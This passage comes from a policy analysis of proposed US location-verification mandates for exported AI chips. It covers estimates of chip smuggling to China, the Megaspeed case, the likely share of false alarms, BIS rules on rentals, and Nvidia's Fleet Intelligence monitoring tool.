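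Flynn's evidence is mostly about products other than AI chips. Some countries are trying to replace American software with open-source alternatives, and some have banned their governments from using certain American programs. Chinese telecommunications companies already sell sensitive systems to American partners. Flynn calls the allies' worries "unfounded", but customers can still refuse to buy because of them.

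AI chips are harder to replace than software, however. A government that dislikes an American office program can often find an adequate substitute, and may save money by switching. A developer that needs tens of thousands of AI chips has far fewer choices, and may also have to rewrite software it built for Nvidia's products.

Even a small loss of sales would cost chip makers much more than compliance. If a mandate reduced foreign orders of a million chips by 1%, chip makers would lose 10,000 sales, worth $300 million at $30,000 each. That is 24 times the highest annual estimate for landmark servers. The industry's cost argument therefore depends mainly on lost sales, but DQIndia's article gives no estimate of them and names no buyer that would switch.

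A loss of this size would also reduce profit by less than the full amount, because chip makers would save the cost of making the unsold chips. In a shortage, they could sell the chips to other customers, possibly at the same price. Lost sales would hurt most in a weak market, when customers have more choice and chip makers have unsold stock.

Some lost sales would be a sign that the mandate worked. A chip maker usually gets paid before a smuggler diverts the chip, so catching smugglers also removes paying customers. In the Super Micro case, the company that prosecutors accuse of diverting servers had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. CBO expects BIS to deny more licences if the bill passes, though it doesn't estimate how many. Some rejected buyers would be smugglers, and others might be honest companies that couldn't meet the new conditions. An estimate of lost revenue would help Congress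 little unless it separated these groups from customers who left out of distrust.

Flynn has a stronger point about the "workload verification methods" that the March version of the bill raised as a possibility. These would check what customers were doing with the chips. The later assessments under the June amendment could still lead Commerce to require something similar, which would put sales at considerably greater risk than a ping would.

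### What foreign customers could buy instead

The rules would cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so a customer trying to avoid the rules would most likely turn to Huawei, whose supply has been limited. The CAIS Action Fund puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20s. The comparison is rough because the two companies' chips differ in computing power, and Huawei's output may well grow. But if Huawei cannot meet demand in China, it will struggle to replace Nvidia elsewhere.

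Official figures for Chinese production may also miss an important source of chips. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on ChinaTalk that Chinese companies will need a licence for any chip that TSMC makes for them using a 14-nanometre or more advanced process, with some technical exceptions. If BIS enforces the rule, Huawei will depend more on factories in China.

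Those factories are relying less on foreign equipment. CSET finds that Chinese toolmakers are steadily gaining market share, particularly in tools that deposit, etch and clean material on silicon wafers. Lithography, which prints the circuit patterns, remains one of China's weakest areas. The industry's argument about competition is therefore more convincing for the 2030s than for the next year or two. A mandate could outlast the current shortage of Chinese chips, and a customer that had switched to Huawei's software might not come back.

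Some customers might respond by renting chips instead of buying them. A foreign company that did not want auditors in its own data centre could use an American cloud provider, which might satisfy Commerce with attestations. Nvidia would still sell the chip, but to the cloud provider. This shift would mainly hurt foreign neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI computing power. It could also be unwelcome to Nvidia, whose interest in Asian neoclouds ChinaTalk attributes partly to a fear of depending on too few customers.

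### Chinese restrictions on American chips

China offers the clearest evidence that distrust can reduce sales. After its cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025, Chinese authorities advised companies not to use the chip, especially in government systems and state-owned firms, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*. That December, President Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200, but analysts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it, TRT World reported.

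The Chinese government also had reason to discourage these purchases because it wants local companies to buy from local chip makers, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains. In 2026 it nevertheless made official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and reports suggest it often ignores grey-market imports. If Chinese leaders had mainly feared hidden tracking, they would probably not have made exceptions for three of the country's most important technology companies. The pattern better fits a government that uses security concerns to support its own industry but still needs American chips.

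The debate in Washington may have cost Nvidia some Chinese sales, because the regulator's complaint mentioned location tracking while Congress was considering it. But the mandate itself could hardly cost Nvidia many more, since the company has stopped selling the H200 to China and American law already keeps its better chips out.

China is also a poor guide to how customers in Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf would behave. Those places have no equivalent of Huawei to protect, and customers there have long known that the United States restricts where its chips can go. Garattoni also describes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. A customer worried about secret trackers might even prefer a check with published rules. A survey of large buyers would test the industry's argument better, as would a comparison of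 orders before and after a seller began to require location checks.

### Whether verified chips would get easier licences

Supporters of the bill argue that location checks could increase exports. If the government can't see where chips go, it has to restrict sales to whole countries, including to their honest companies. O'Gara and colleagues argue that accurate location reports would let owners prove that they had not diverted their chips, which could make the controls easier to comply with. IAPS also thinks that verification could reduce the need for country-wide bans and licence requirements.

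The idea is sometimes called "trusted trade", and it has become more valuable since BIS extended its licence requirements in November. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia import a very large number of AI chips for the size of their economies, McGuire said. Staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could slow exports, according to Bloomberg reporting to which CSET's Jacob Feldgoise contributed. If a good record on location checks got a buyer's next licence approved a month sooner, the saving on a $30,000 chip would be about $250 by the earlier calculation, far more than the pings cost.

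But the Chip Security Act does not guarantee any such benefit. The original version mentioned larger and faster shipments only in its findings, which do not bind BIS, and the June amendment would only require Commerce to tell Congress whether it could loosen any controls. Commerce could say no, or recommend a change and not make it, and exporters would still have to pay for the checks.

Tying licensing more closely to security would not necessarily loosen controls. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS place more restrictions on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse, and spare those with suitable security features. Existing controls would stay in place, so a chip maker's only reward would be avoiding the new restrictions. The proposed security features also go well beyond location checks, and include metering a chip's use and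 limiting its connections to other chips.

Congress could offer exporters something more definite, such as a 30-day deadline for BIS to decide on a new licence for any buyer whose chips had passed every check for a year. The deadline would not oblige BIS to approve the sale, so it would do little to weaken security as long as BIS had enough staff to examine each application properly. The ten employees in CBO's estimate would probably not be enough, since they would also have to write the rules and look for unlicensed exporters.

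## How much illegal diversion would a mandate detect or prevent?

Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how many chips smugglers would otherwise get into China. If they divert one exported chip in 50, even a mediocre check will find many of them, but at one in 1,000 the same check will mostly bother honest customers. Nobody has a count. The evidence consists of a few estimates with very wide ranges, some trade records and a growing number of criminal cases.

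### What Nvidia has said about diversion

Prosecutors in Singapore had already charged executives of one Nvidia customer with defrauding server suppliers when Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. Nvidia's position changed a little in October 2026, when a spokesperson said that "government and media have found insignificant diversion". On 1 December, Huang told House members under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but he would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. In written testimony to the Senate two days later, he still said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them (International Business Times' *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling*).

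The October statement was about other people's findings, which were already substantial. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said that, since President Trump returned to office, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). Some of the accused have pleaded guilty and others deny the charges.

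Illegal diversion may still look "insignificant" to Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025 was roughly 3% of the world's stock but about a third of China's. The share of China's stock matters more for judging export controls, since they are meant to limit what China has.

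### How researchers estimate the total

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS based the estimate on a simulation of two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and send part of the stock to China. The simulation produces a range of totals by repeatedly drawing random values for uncertain inputs, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders.

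CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's estimate, from April 2026, is more recent and covers both 2024 and 2025. It counts in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power in which a newer chip such as the B200 is worth more than one H100. Epoch AI approached the total from two directions:

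- Its diversion estimate starts with public allegations about chips that left legal channels, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it for smuggling that nobody has discovered. The median result is about 530,000.
- Its resale estimate starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by what each might sell in a year, mostly between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median result is about 700,000.

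Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, and got a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table gives the estimates as numbers of chips. ChinaTalk's figure comes from its analyst Aqib Zakaria, who extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central estimate (chips) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
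| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

The three central estimates are fairly close, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS model, and Epoch AI borrowed from it for the resale estimate, so an error in the CNAS assumptions could affect all three.

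The biggest unknown in Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Nobody has data on chips that would settle what that share is. Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

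The allegations are also concentrated in two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list, or nearly 90%. Prosecutors have one guilty plea in the Super Micro case and have announced no charges in the Megaspeed case. Epoch AI allows for this by letting the Megaspeed figure fall as low as zero in its simulations.

### What trade records add

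Customs data provides a check on the scale of smuggling without requiring a guess about how much goes unnoticed. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis from September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones, so smuggling would be expected to produce this kind of gap. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, for instance when one country records where goods were made and the other records where they went next, so the $3 billion is only an indication of scale.

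At the other extreme, researchers count only the chips they can trace one by one. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named. This method would miss a server that a smuggler declared as an "adapter module".

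The purchases C4ADS documented are much smaller than the estimates, which leaves some room to doubt the estimates. But the true total could be close to what C4ADS found only if nearly all of the large allegations were false, and Hsu's guilty plea alone covers exports and attempted exports worth more than ten times as much.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) brings together the press reports on it. From 2023 to November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. US officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent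 some chips to China.

The most important evidence comes from Nvidia, which audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips but could not find the other 50,000 or so. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many the warehouses held. In November 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one". A few weeks later he told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the committee's account in The Business Times.

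Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June its agents visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), the New York Times reported that the handover came after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the Commerce agents, but Commerce says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply the company. Unlike a conviction, the listing requires no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

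Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling, but The Information cites two unnamed sources who say that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips through Chinese companies. That would be close to Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling in 2025, though it is unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed bought.

A mandate would have made the dispute over the 50,000 chips easier to resolve. If the chips were boxed in a warehouse, they could not have responded to a ping, but Megaspeed would still have had to account for them by some accepted method on a fixed schedule, and auditors could have switched on a sample. Without a mandate, the search began only after officials had become suspicious.

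A mandate would have done nothing about the other 86,000 chips, which could have passed every location check while Alibaba used them. It also would not have settled who owns Megaspeed. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, its purchases would have needed a licence wherever the chips were.

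### What BIS can do with its resources

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 for all its export control work, not just chips, according to CNAS. The White House asked for $313 million for fiscal year 2026 and $450 million for 2027. CNAS calculates that smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, compared with a BIS enforcement budget of about $55 million.

More money would not immediately give BIS more experienced people. Tom's Hardware reports that the agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and that the Iran war took up much of its senior officials' time from late February 2026 (*US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*).

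BIS does have strong penalties. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods, for illegal exports worth $126 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). But the shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, and Applied Materials is large enough to pay. BIS needs early information more than bigger fines to deal with shell companies that soon disappear.

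Cheap automated checks are attractive for this reason, and Avellar and Grunewald propose making pings the first line of detection. Suppose there are 1,000 foreign data centres with controlled chips and BIS can inspect 100 a year. Without other information, BIS would inspect each site once a decade on average. If pings showed that many chips had stopped responding at 50 of the sites, BIS could inspect those first and finish within six months, although the missing responses would not prove smuggling.

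### How many alarms would be false

An automated check helps BIS only if its staff can deal with the alarms. The share of alarms that point to real smuggling depends on how common smuggling is and how good the check is.

Take one million exported chips and a check that flags 90% of the diverted ones, but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real system. If *D* is the share of chips that smugglers have diverted, the share of alarms that are false is

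0.01 × (1 − *D*) / (0.01 × (1 − *D*) + 0.9 × *D*)

The table shows the result for two values of *D*. The last three rows add a second check, perhaps a video inspection, of only the flagged chips. This check confirms diversion for 90% of the diverted chips and, wrongly, for 5% of the others.

| | 2% diverted | 0.1% diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Diverted chips flagged | 18,000 | 900 |
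| Honest chips flagged | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 35% | 92% |
| Diverted chips confirmed by the second check | 16,200 | 810 |
| Honest chips still under suspicion | 490 | 500 |
| Share of remaining alarms that are false | 3% | 38% |

Almost the same number of honest customers' chips come under suspicion in both cases, so the burden on those customers hardly changes, but the benefit is 20 times greater when 2% of the chips are missing. If Nvidia were right that diversion is insignificant, the case for checking every chip would be weak even if the technology worked perfectly.

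In both cases, the second check clears 95% of the false alarms. It also clears some smugglers, so the two checks together catch 81% of diverted chips instead of 90%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

With these error rates, half of the first alarms are genuine when smugglers divert about 1.1% of the chips. Most published estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress assumed in a scenario for 2026 that smuggling would amount to 4% of planned American chip production, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Both this figure and Epoch AI's 3% of world computing power include chips that never leave the United States in the total, so the share of exported chips would be higher. A rate of 0.1% is hard to defend now, because even out of five million exported chips it would come to only 5,000, and Epoch AI counts about 80,000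 in the Super Micro case alone.

Counting individual chips also overstates the false-alarm problem, because smugglers tend to take chips in batches. An honest customer with 1,000 chips would have about ten flagged by mistake, and rarely more than 20 if the mistakes were independent, whereas a customer that had diverted 200 of its 1,000 chips would have nearly 190 flagged. After allowing for network failures, BIS could ignore scattered alarms and concentrate on customers with an unusual number.

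Commerce could reduce false alarms further by starting with countries where smuggling is common. Suppose that all 20,000 diverted chips in the 2% case came from a group of 200,000 in high-risk countries. Checking only that group would still flag 18,000 diverted chips, but it would cut false alarms from 9,800 to 1,800. Smugglers would then have a reason to move elsewhere, so Commerce would have to review its list regularly.

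If a mandate deterred smugglers from using registered chips, nearly every alarm would eventually come from an honest customer, and companies could reasonably complain that the system no longer caught anyone. Commerce would also have to judge the mandate by other evidence, such as the price and supply of banned chips in China.

A mandate would also produce better evidence of how much smuggling there is, which CNAS considers a benefit of location checks. Even a one-year trial in Malaysia and Singapore would probably narrow the estimates more than another simulation based on newspaper reports.

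### Finding diverted chips and preventing diversion

Location checks usually catch a chip only after it has been diverted. By then it may be running in Shenzhen, where BIS cannot seize it, and the bill does not provide for switching it off. The mandate would prevent diversion mainly by cutting off the buyer before the next delivery.

How much this helps depends on how quickly smugglers can replace the buyer. Suppose a front company diverts chips at a steady rate for *L* months until a check exposes it, and the smugglers then need *S* months to set up another one and find a supplier. The share of the trade that continues is

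*L* / (*L* + *S*)

If exposure takes six months and a replacement takes three, two-thirds of the trade continues. If exposure takes one month, the share falls to a quarter. A fast check that misses some chips may therefore prevent more smuggling than a thorough audit once a year. Long delays before installation also allow more smuggling, because they lengthen *L*.

Sellers could also make it slower for smugglers to replace front companies. Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need. A seller could limit a new customer's first order and deliver more only after those chips passed a check. Smugglers would then have to install the first batch abroad and keep it there before they could get a larger one to divert.

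Most of the alleged smuggling took a route that the bill would cover. In the two biggest cases, a company in Southeast Asia bought servers openly and then allegedly passed them on. But investigators are more likely to notice big cases, and many sellers in the Chinese market deal in a few dozen chips at a time. Some of those chips may have been bought in the United States, where the bill would require no check.

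### Licensed sales to China

Location checks have no effect on chips that the United States allows China to buy. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce supply for American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also requires a chip's memory bandwidth to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" (TPP), the official measure of computing power, to be below 21,000.

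The House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of these licences on 19 November 2026. Commerce approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military.

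Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. None had shipped by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). Grunewald estimates about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy, and Nvidia has since stopped the shipments.

Still, the approvals show that licensing policy could easily matter more than enforcement. An H200 has about as much computing power as an H100, so 879,000 chips of this class would have added more computing power than smugglers delivered in 2024 and 2025 combined, by Epoch AI's median estimate. A government that approved sales on this scale would gain little from stopping the smuggling of the same chips, although it might still want to keep the newer Blackwell chips out.

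### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Renting is probably a bigger gap than licensed sales. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together provide almost half of the computing power available to China's AI developers.

BIS released an interim rule on rentals on 16 November 2026, while Congress was still working on the Chip Security Act. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Data centres that already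 serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that share work, so a Chinese company could perhaps stay below it by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. Those chips would be enough to run existing models for many users, but they would be much less useful for training one large model, which normally needs the chips to work together.

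Enforcement depends on knowing the customer. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licences for the five Southeast Asian and Latin American countries the rule adds, but they have to report monthly. Katten also notes that the rule abolishes the Data Center Validated End-User programme. This ends the programme's inventory reports, which slightly strengthens the case for new checks.

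The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that a company that only provides computing power is not exporting, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals (The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). If a court disagreed, much of the rental business could resume unless Congress changed the law.

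If the rule holds, smuggling may become more attractive. A Chinese developer that could legally rent chips in Johor had little reason to pay black-market prices for the same chips at home. Once renting requires a licence that BIS may refuse, some of that demand will probably move to smugglers, and location checks will become more useful. Licensed sales reduce the demand for smuggled chips by giving Chinese companies a legal alternative. An estimate of smuggling in 2025 is therefore only a rough guide to smuggling under the rules of 2027.

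### China's own chips

A mandate cannot affect the chips that Chinese companies design and make for themselves. Those chips have mattered less for developing leading models than their numbers might suggest. CNAS reports that, of the 22 notable AI models built exclusively in China by 2025 whose hardware was public, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and the upper end of its range is more than half. On the median estimate, even a mandate that stopped all smuggling from the start would have left China with the other two-thirds, which it had imported legally or made at home, plus whatever its companies rented abroad. As Chinese factories produce more and better chips, the same number of smuggled chips will make up a smaller share of the total, so a mandate would do most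 to limit China's computing power in its first few years.

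## Could voluntary tracking by chip makers replace a mandate?

A mandate would be most useful in its first few years, but Commerce could take a year after enactment to finish its rules. Nvidia already has a working tool, Fleet Intelligence, and announced on 30 November 2026 that some foreign customers would have to use it. The tool could probably do much of the technical work of a location check, but it is a weak substitute for a legal requirement because Nvidia decides who must use it and what happens after a failed check. Still, Congress may seem to have less reason to legislate if Nvidia can find missing chips itself.

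### What Fleet Intelligence collects

In December 2025, Nvidia presented the software as a way for data-centre operators to look after their GPUs. Operators could watch power use, temperature and memory bandwidth, spot failing parts and confirm that all their machines had the same settings. The service was "opt-in" and "customer-installed". Operators who wanted it would install a small program, called an agent, on each server, which would send readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia.

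Nvidia also said the software agent only reads data and cannot change a GPU's configuration or operation, so it gives the company no way to switch off a smuggled chip. Nvidia again denied that its GPUs have backdoors or kill switches, and said they have no hardware tracking technology either.

The tool became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It is free, and Nvidia offers a daily identity check with it. The agent requests firmware and configuration measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates stored on the device. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with the values Nvidia expects for that firmware and returns a pass or fail.

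The identity check works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips can join the service but can't use the check, which is a serious gap for enforcement because the Hsu and Super Micro cases both involved Hopper chips.

Operators can download an inventory of their machines, which can include each server's city, country, coordinates and public network address, along with serial numbers and the latest identity result, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*. Nvidia can sign the file digitally, which lets an auditor see whether anyone has edited it but does not prove that the coordinates are correct.

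### How the tool estimates location

The version Nvidia demonstrated in 2025 relied on network delay, but TecnoAndroid notes that the company has not said exactly how it will verify location in audits. The inventory lists identity and location as separate fields, so the service may or may not check them together.

A smuggler might be able to pass the location and identity checks with different machines. Suppose the smuggler leaves an ordinary server in Singapore and moves the GPUs to Shenzhen. The server runs the agent, so its network address and response times are consistent with Singapore. When Nvidia asks for proof of identity, the server forwards the request to a GPU in Shenzhen, which signs a genuine reply. Forwarding adds at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, which a service could detect if it timed the signed reply strictly enough, but not if it timed only the server's ordinary messages.

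Customers also control parts of the system. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the customer's own agent supplies the labels that group machines by data centre, so an auditor should not rely on them. Nvidia's *Usage* gives a command for withdrawing a machine, after which the agent sends Nvidia no more data. It also describes an offline mode that saves readings to a file, which could help at air-gapped sites. However, there would be no network delay to measure, and the operator would have the file before the auditor did.

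Nvidia has made the tool more useful for audits over time. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe an audit trail of machines that the service removes after they have been offline for a long time. Those machines still appear in the inventory. The notes also list a bug, since fixed, that produced duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. Duplicates that are a nuisance in maintenance could lead smuggling investigators to suspect an honest customer of forgery.

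### What Nvidia announced in November

In a statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence "for non-US Neocloud providers". These providers could use the results to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Other foreign buyers, such as universities and manufacturers with their own data centres, can apparently still decline the software.

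It is not known when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to customers who refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Nvidia could stop supplying them, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no penalties. A customer that already had all the chips it wanted would lose little by refusing.

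The tool covers at least 100,000 GPUs, which is clearly a small share of Nvidia's exports, although there is no sound public count of those exports. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and South Korea's plans involve more than 250,000, according to Quiver Quantitative. Some of the covered GPUs may be in the United States, since Lambda, an American cloud company, was an early user.

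### How the two approaches differ

The table compares Nvidia's scheme with the June amendment to the Chip Security Act. Several entries are provisional because Nvidia has published few details and Commerce has not written any rules.

| | Nvidia's scheme | The Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Non-US neoclouds, plus anyone who opts in | Buyers of covered chips abroad, whoever made the chips |
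| Who sees the data | The customer and Nvidia, and BIS in an audit | The exporter or auditor, and Commerce if it asks |
| Who audits the auditor | Nvidia's board; BIS may inspect sites | Commerce, which answers to Congress and the courts |
| After a failed check | Nvidia decides | The rules could require a report to BIS |
| Who can withdraw it | Nvidia, at any time | Congress; Commerce can change the details |

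Whether tracking is voluntary or mandatory, it would be difficult to audit the company that does the checking. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so outsiders can see what the agent collects and sends. But Nvidia's own servers produce the pass or fail result, and outsiders can't tell from the code whether Nvidia investigates failures properly. To judge that, an independent auditor would need to see the failed checks and visit some of the sites, including a few that had passed. A mandate would give Commerce the authority to arrange this, but Commerce would still lack the inspectors and accredited auditors to do it.

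Nvidia can withdraw the scheme, and its reasons for having one may not last. It made the announcement the day before Jensen Huang was due to face House committees, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. If Congress loses interest and customers complain, Nvidia could make the tool optional again as quickly as it made it compulsory. A public commitment to run it for five years would help, but customers and BIS would probably have no way to enforce it.

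### When a profitable customer fails a check

Nvidia would have to investigate the same customers it profits from. Suppose a neocloud spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia chips, and half of that is profit for Nvidia. Then 5% of its chips stop responding to location checks, and the neocloud says they are in storage. If Nvidia stops selling to the neocloud, it loses $500 million a year in profit. If it accepts the explanation and keeps selling, and 5% of the next year's chips go to China, the diverted chips would be worth $50 million. The maximum fine would be twice that, or $100 million, and BIS would first have to establish that Nvidia had the required knowledge.

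These numbers are only an illustration, and fines are not Nvidia's only concern. Executives could face criminal charges if they knowingly supplied a smuggler. Allegations of diversion were also among the reasons a credit rating agency warned of a possible downgrade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Nvidia did eventually stop selling to Megaspeed, a very large customer, despite its conflict of interest.

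But the Megaspeed case also shows why outsiders may not accept a seller's own findings. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed Huang's claim to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips and said some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, Representative Brian Mast said the company had probably had controls "like a video game chip making company" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

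Nvidia is changing its management in response. A new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, and a new vice-president will lead a team that assesses the national security risks of products and customers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The vice-president and the chief security officer will report to Huang. Infobae cites Reuters' concern that the new structure concentrates power in Huang, the chief executive. A board committee on export controls, created on 17 November, may be a better safeguard because the compliance teams will also report to it. But its members still have a duty to shareholders, who benefit from sales.

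A mandate would give a compliance officer grounds to refuse if a sales manager wanted to wait another month before telling BIS. It would not entirely remove the exporter's conflict of interest, since the exporter might still run the checks.

### What a voluntary scheme does better

Speed is the best argument for voluntary tracking. The software exists, and Nvidia could require it in its next contracts without waiting for Congress. Nvidia can also change its terms quickly when the risks change. Tom's Hardware reports, for example, that it has warned neoclouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49%.

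Voluntary tracking would also be easier to update. If someone found a way to fool the location check, Nvidia could release a new version within days or weeks, while Commerce might need months to amend a rule that specified the old method. This is a good reason for Commerce to set a reliability standard instead of prescribing particular software, and the June amendment allows this.

Commercial uses make the scheme cheaper and could reduce false alarms. An operator who uses Fleet Intelligence to find overheating chips already has staff watching for machines that go offline, and has its own reasons to repair them. If the tool were used only for enforcement, the operator would have less reason to fix a broken connection until BIS complained.

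Foreign customers may also find a condition in a supplier's contract easier to accept than an American law. This advantage shrank when Nvidia began requiring its previously optional tool specifically for BIS audits, because a suspicious government could now reasonably regard it as an American enforcement tool.

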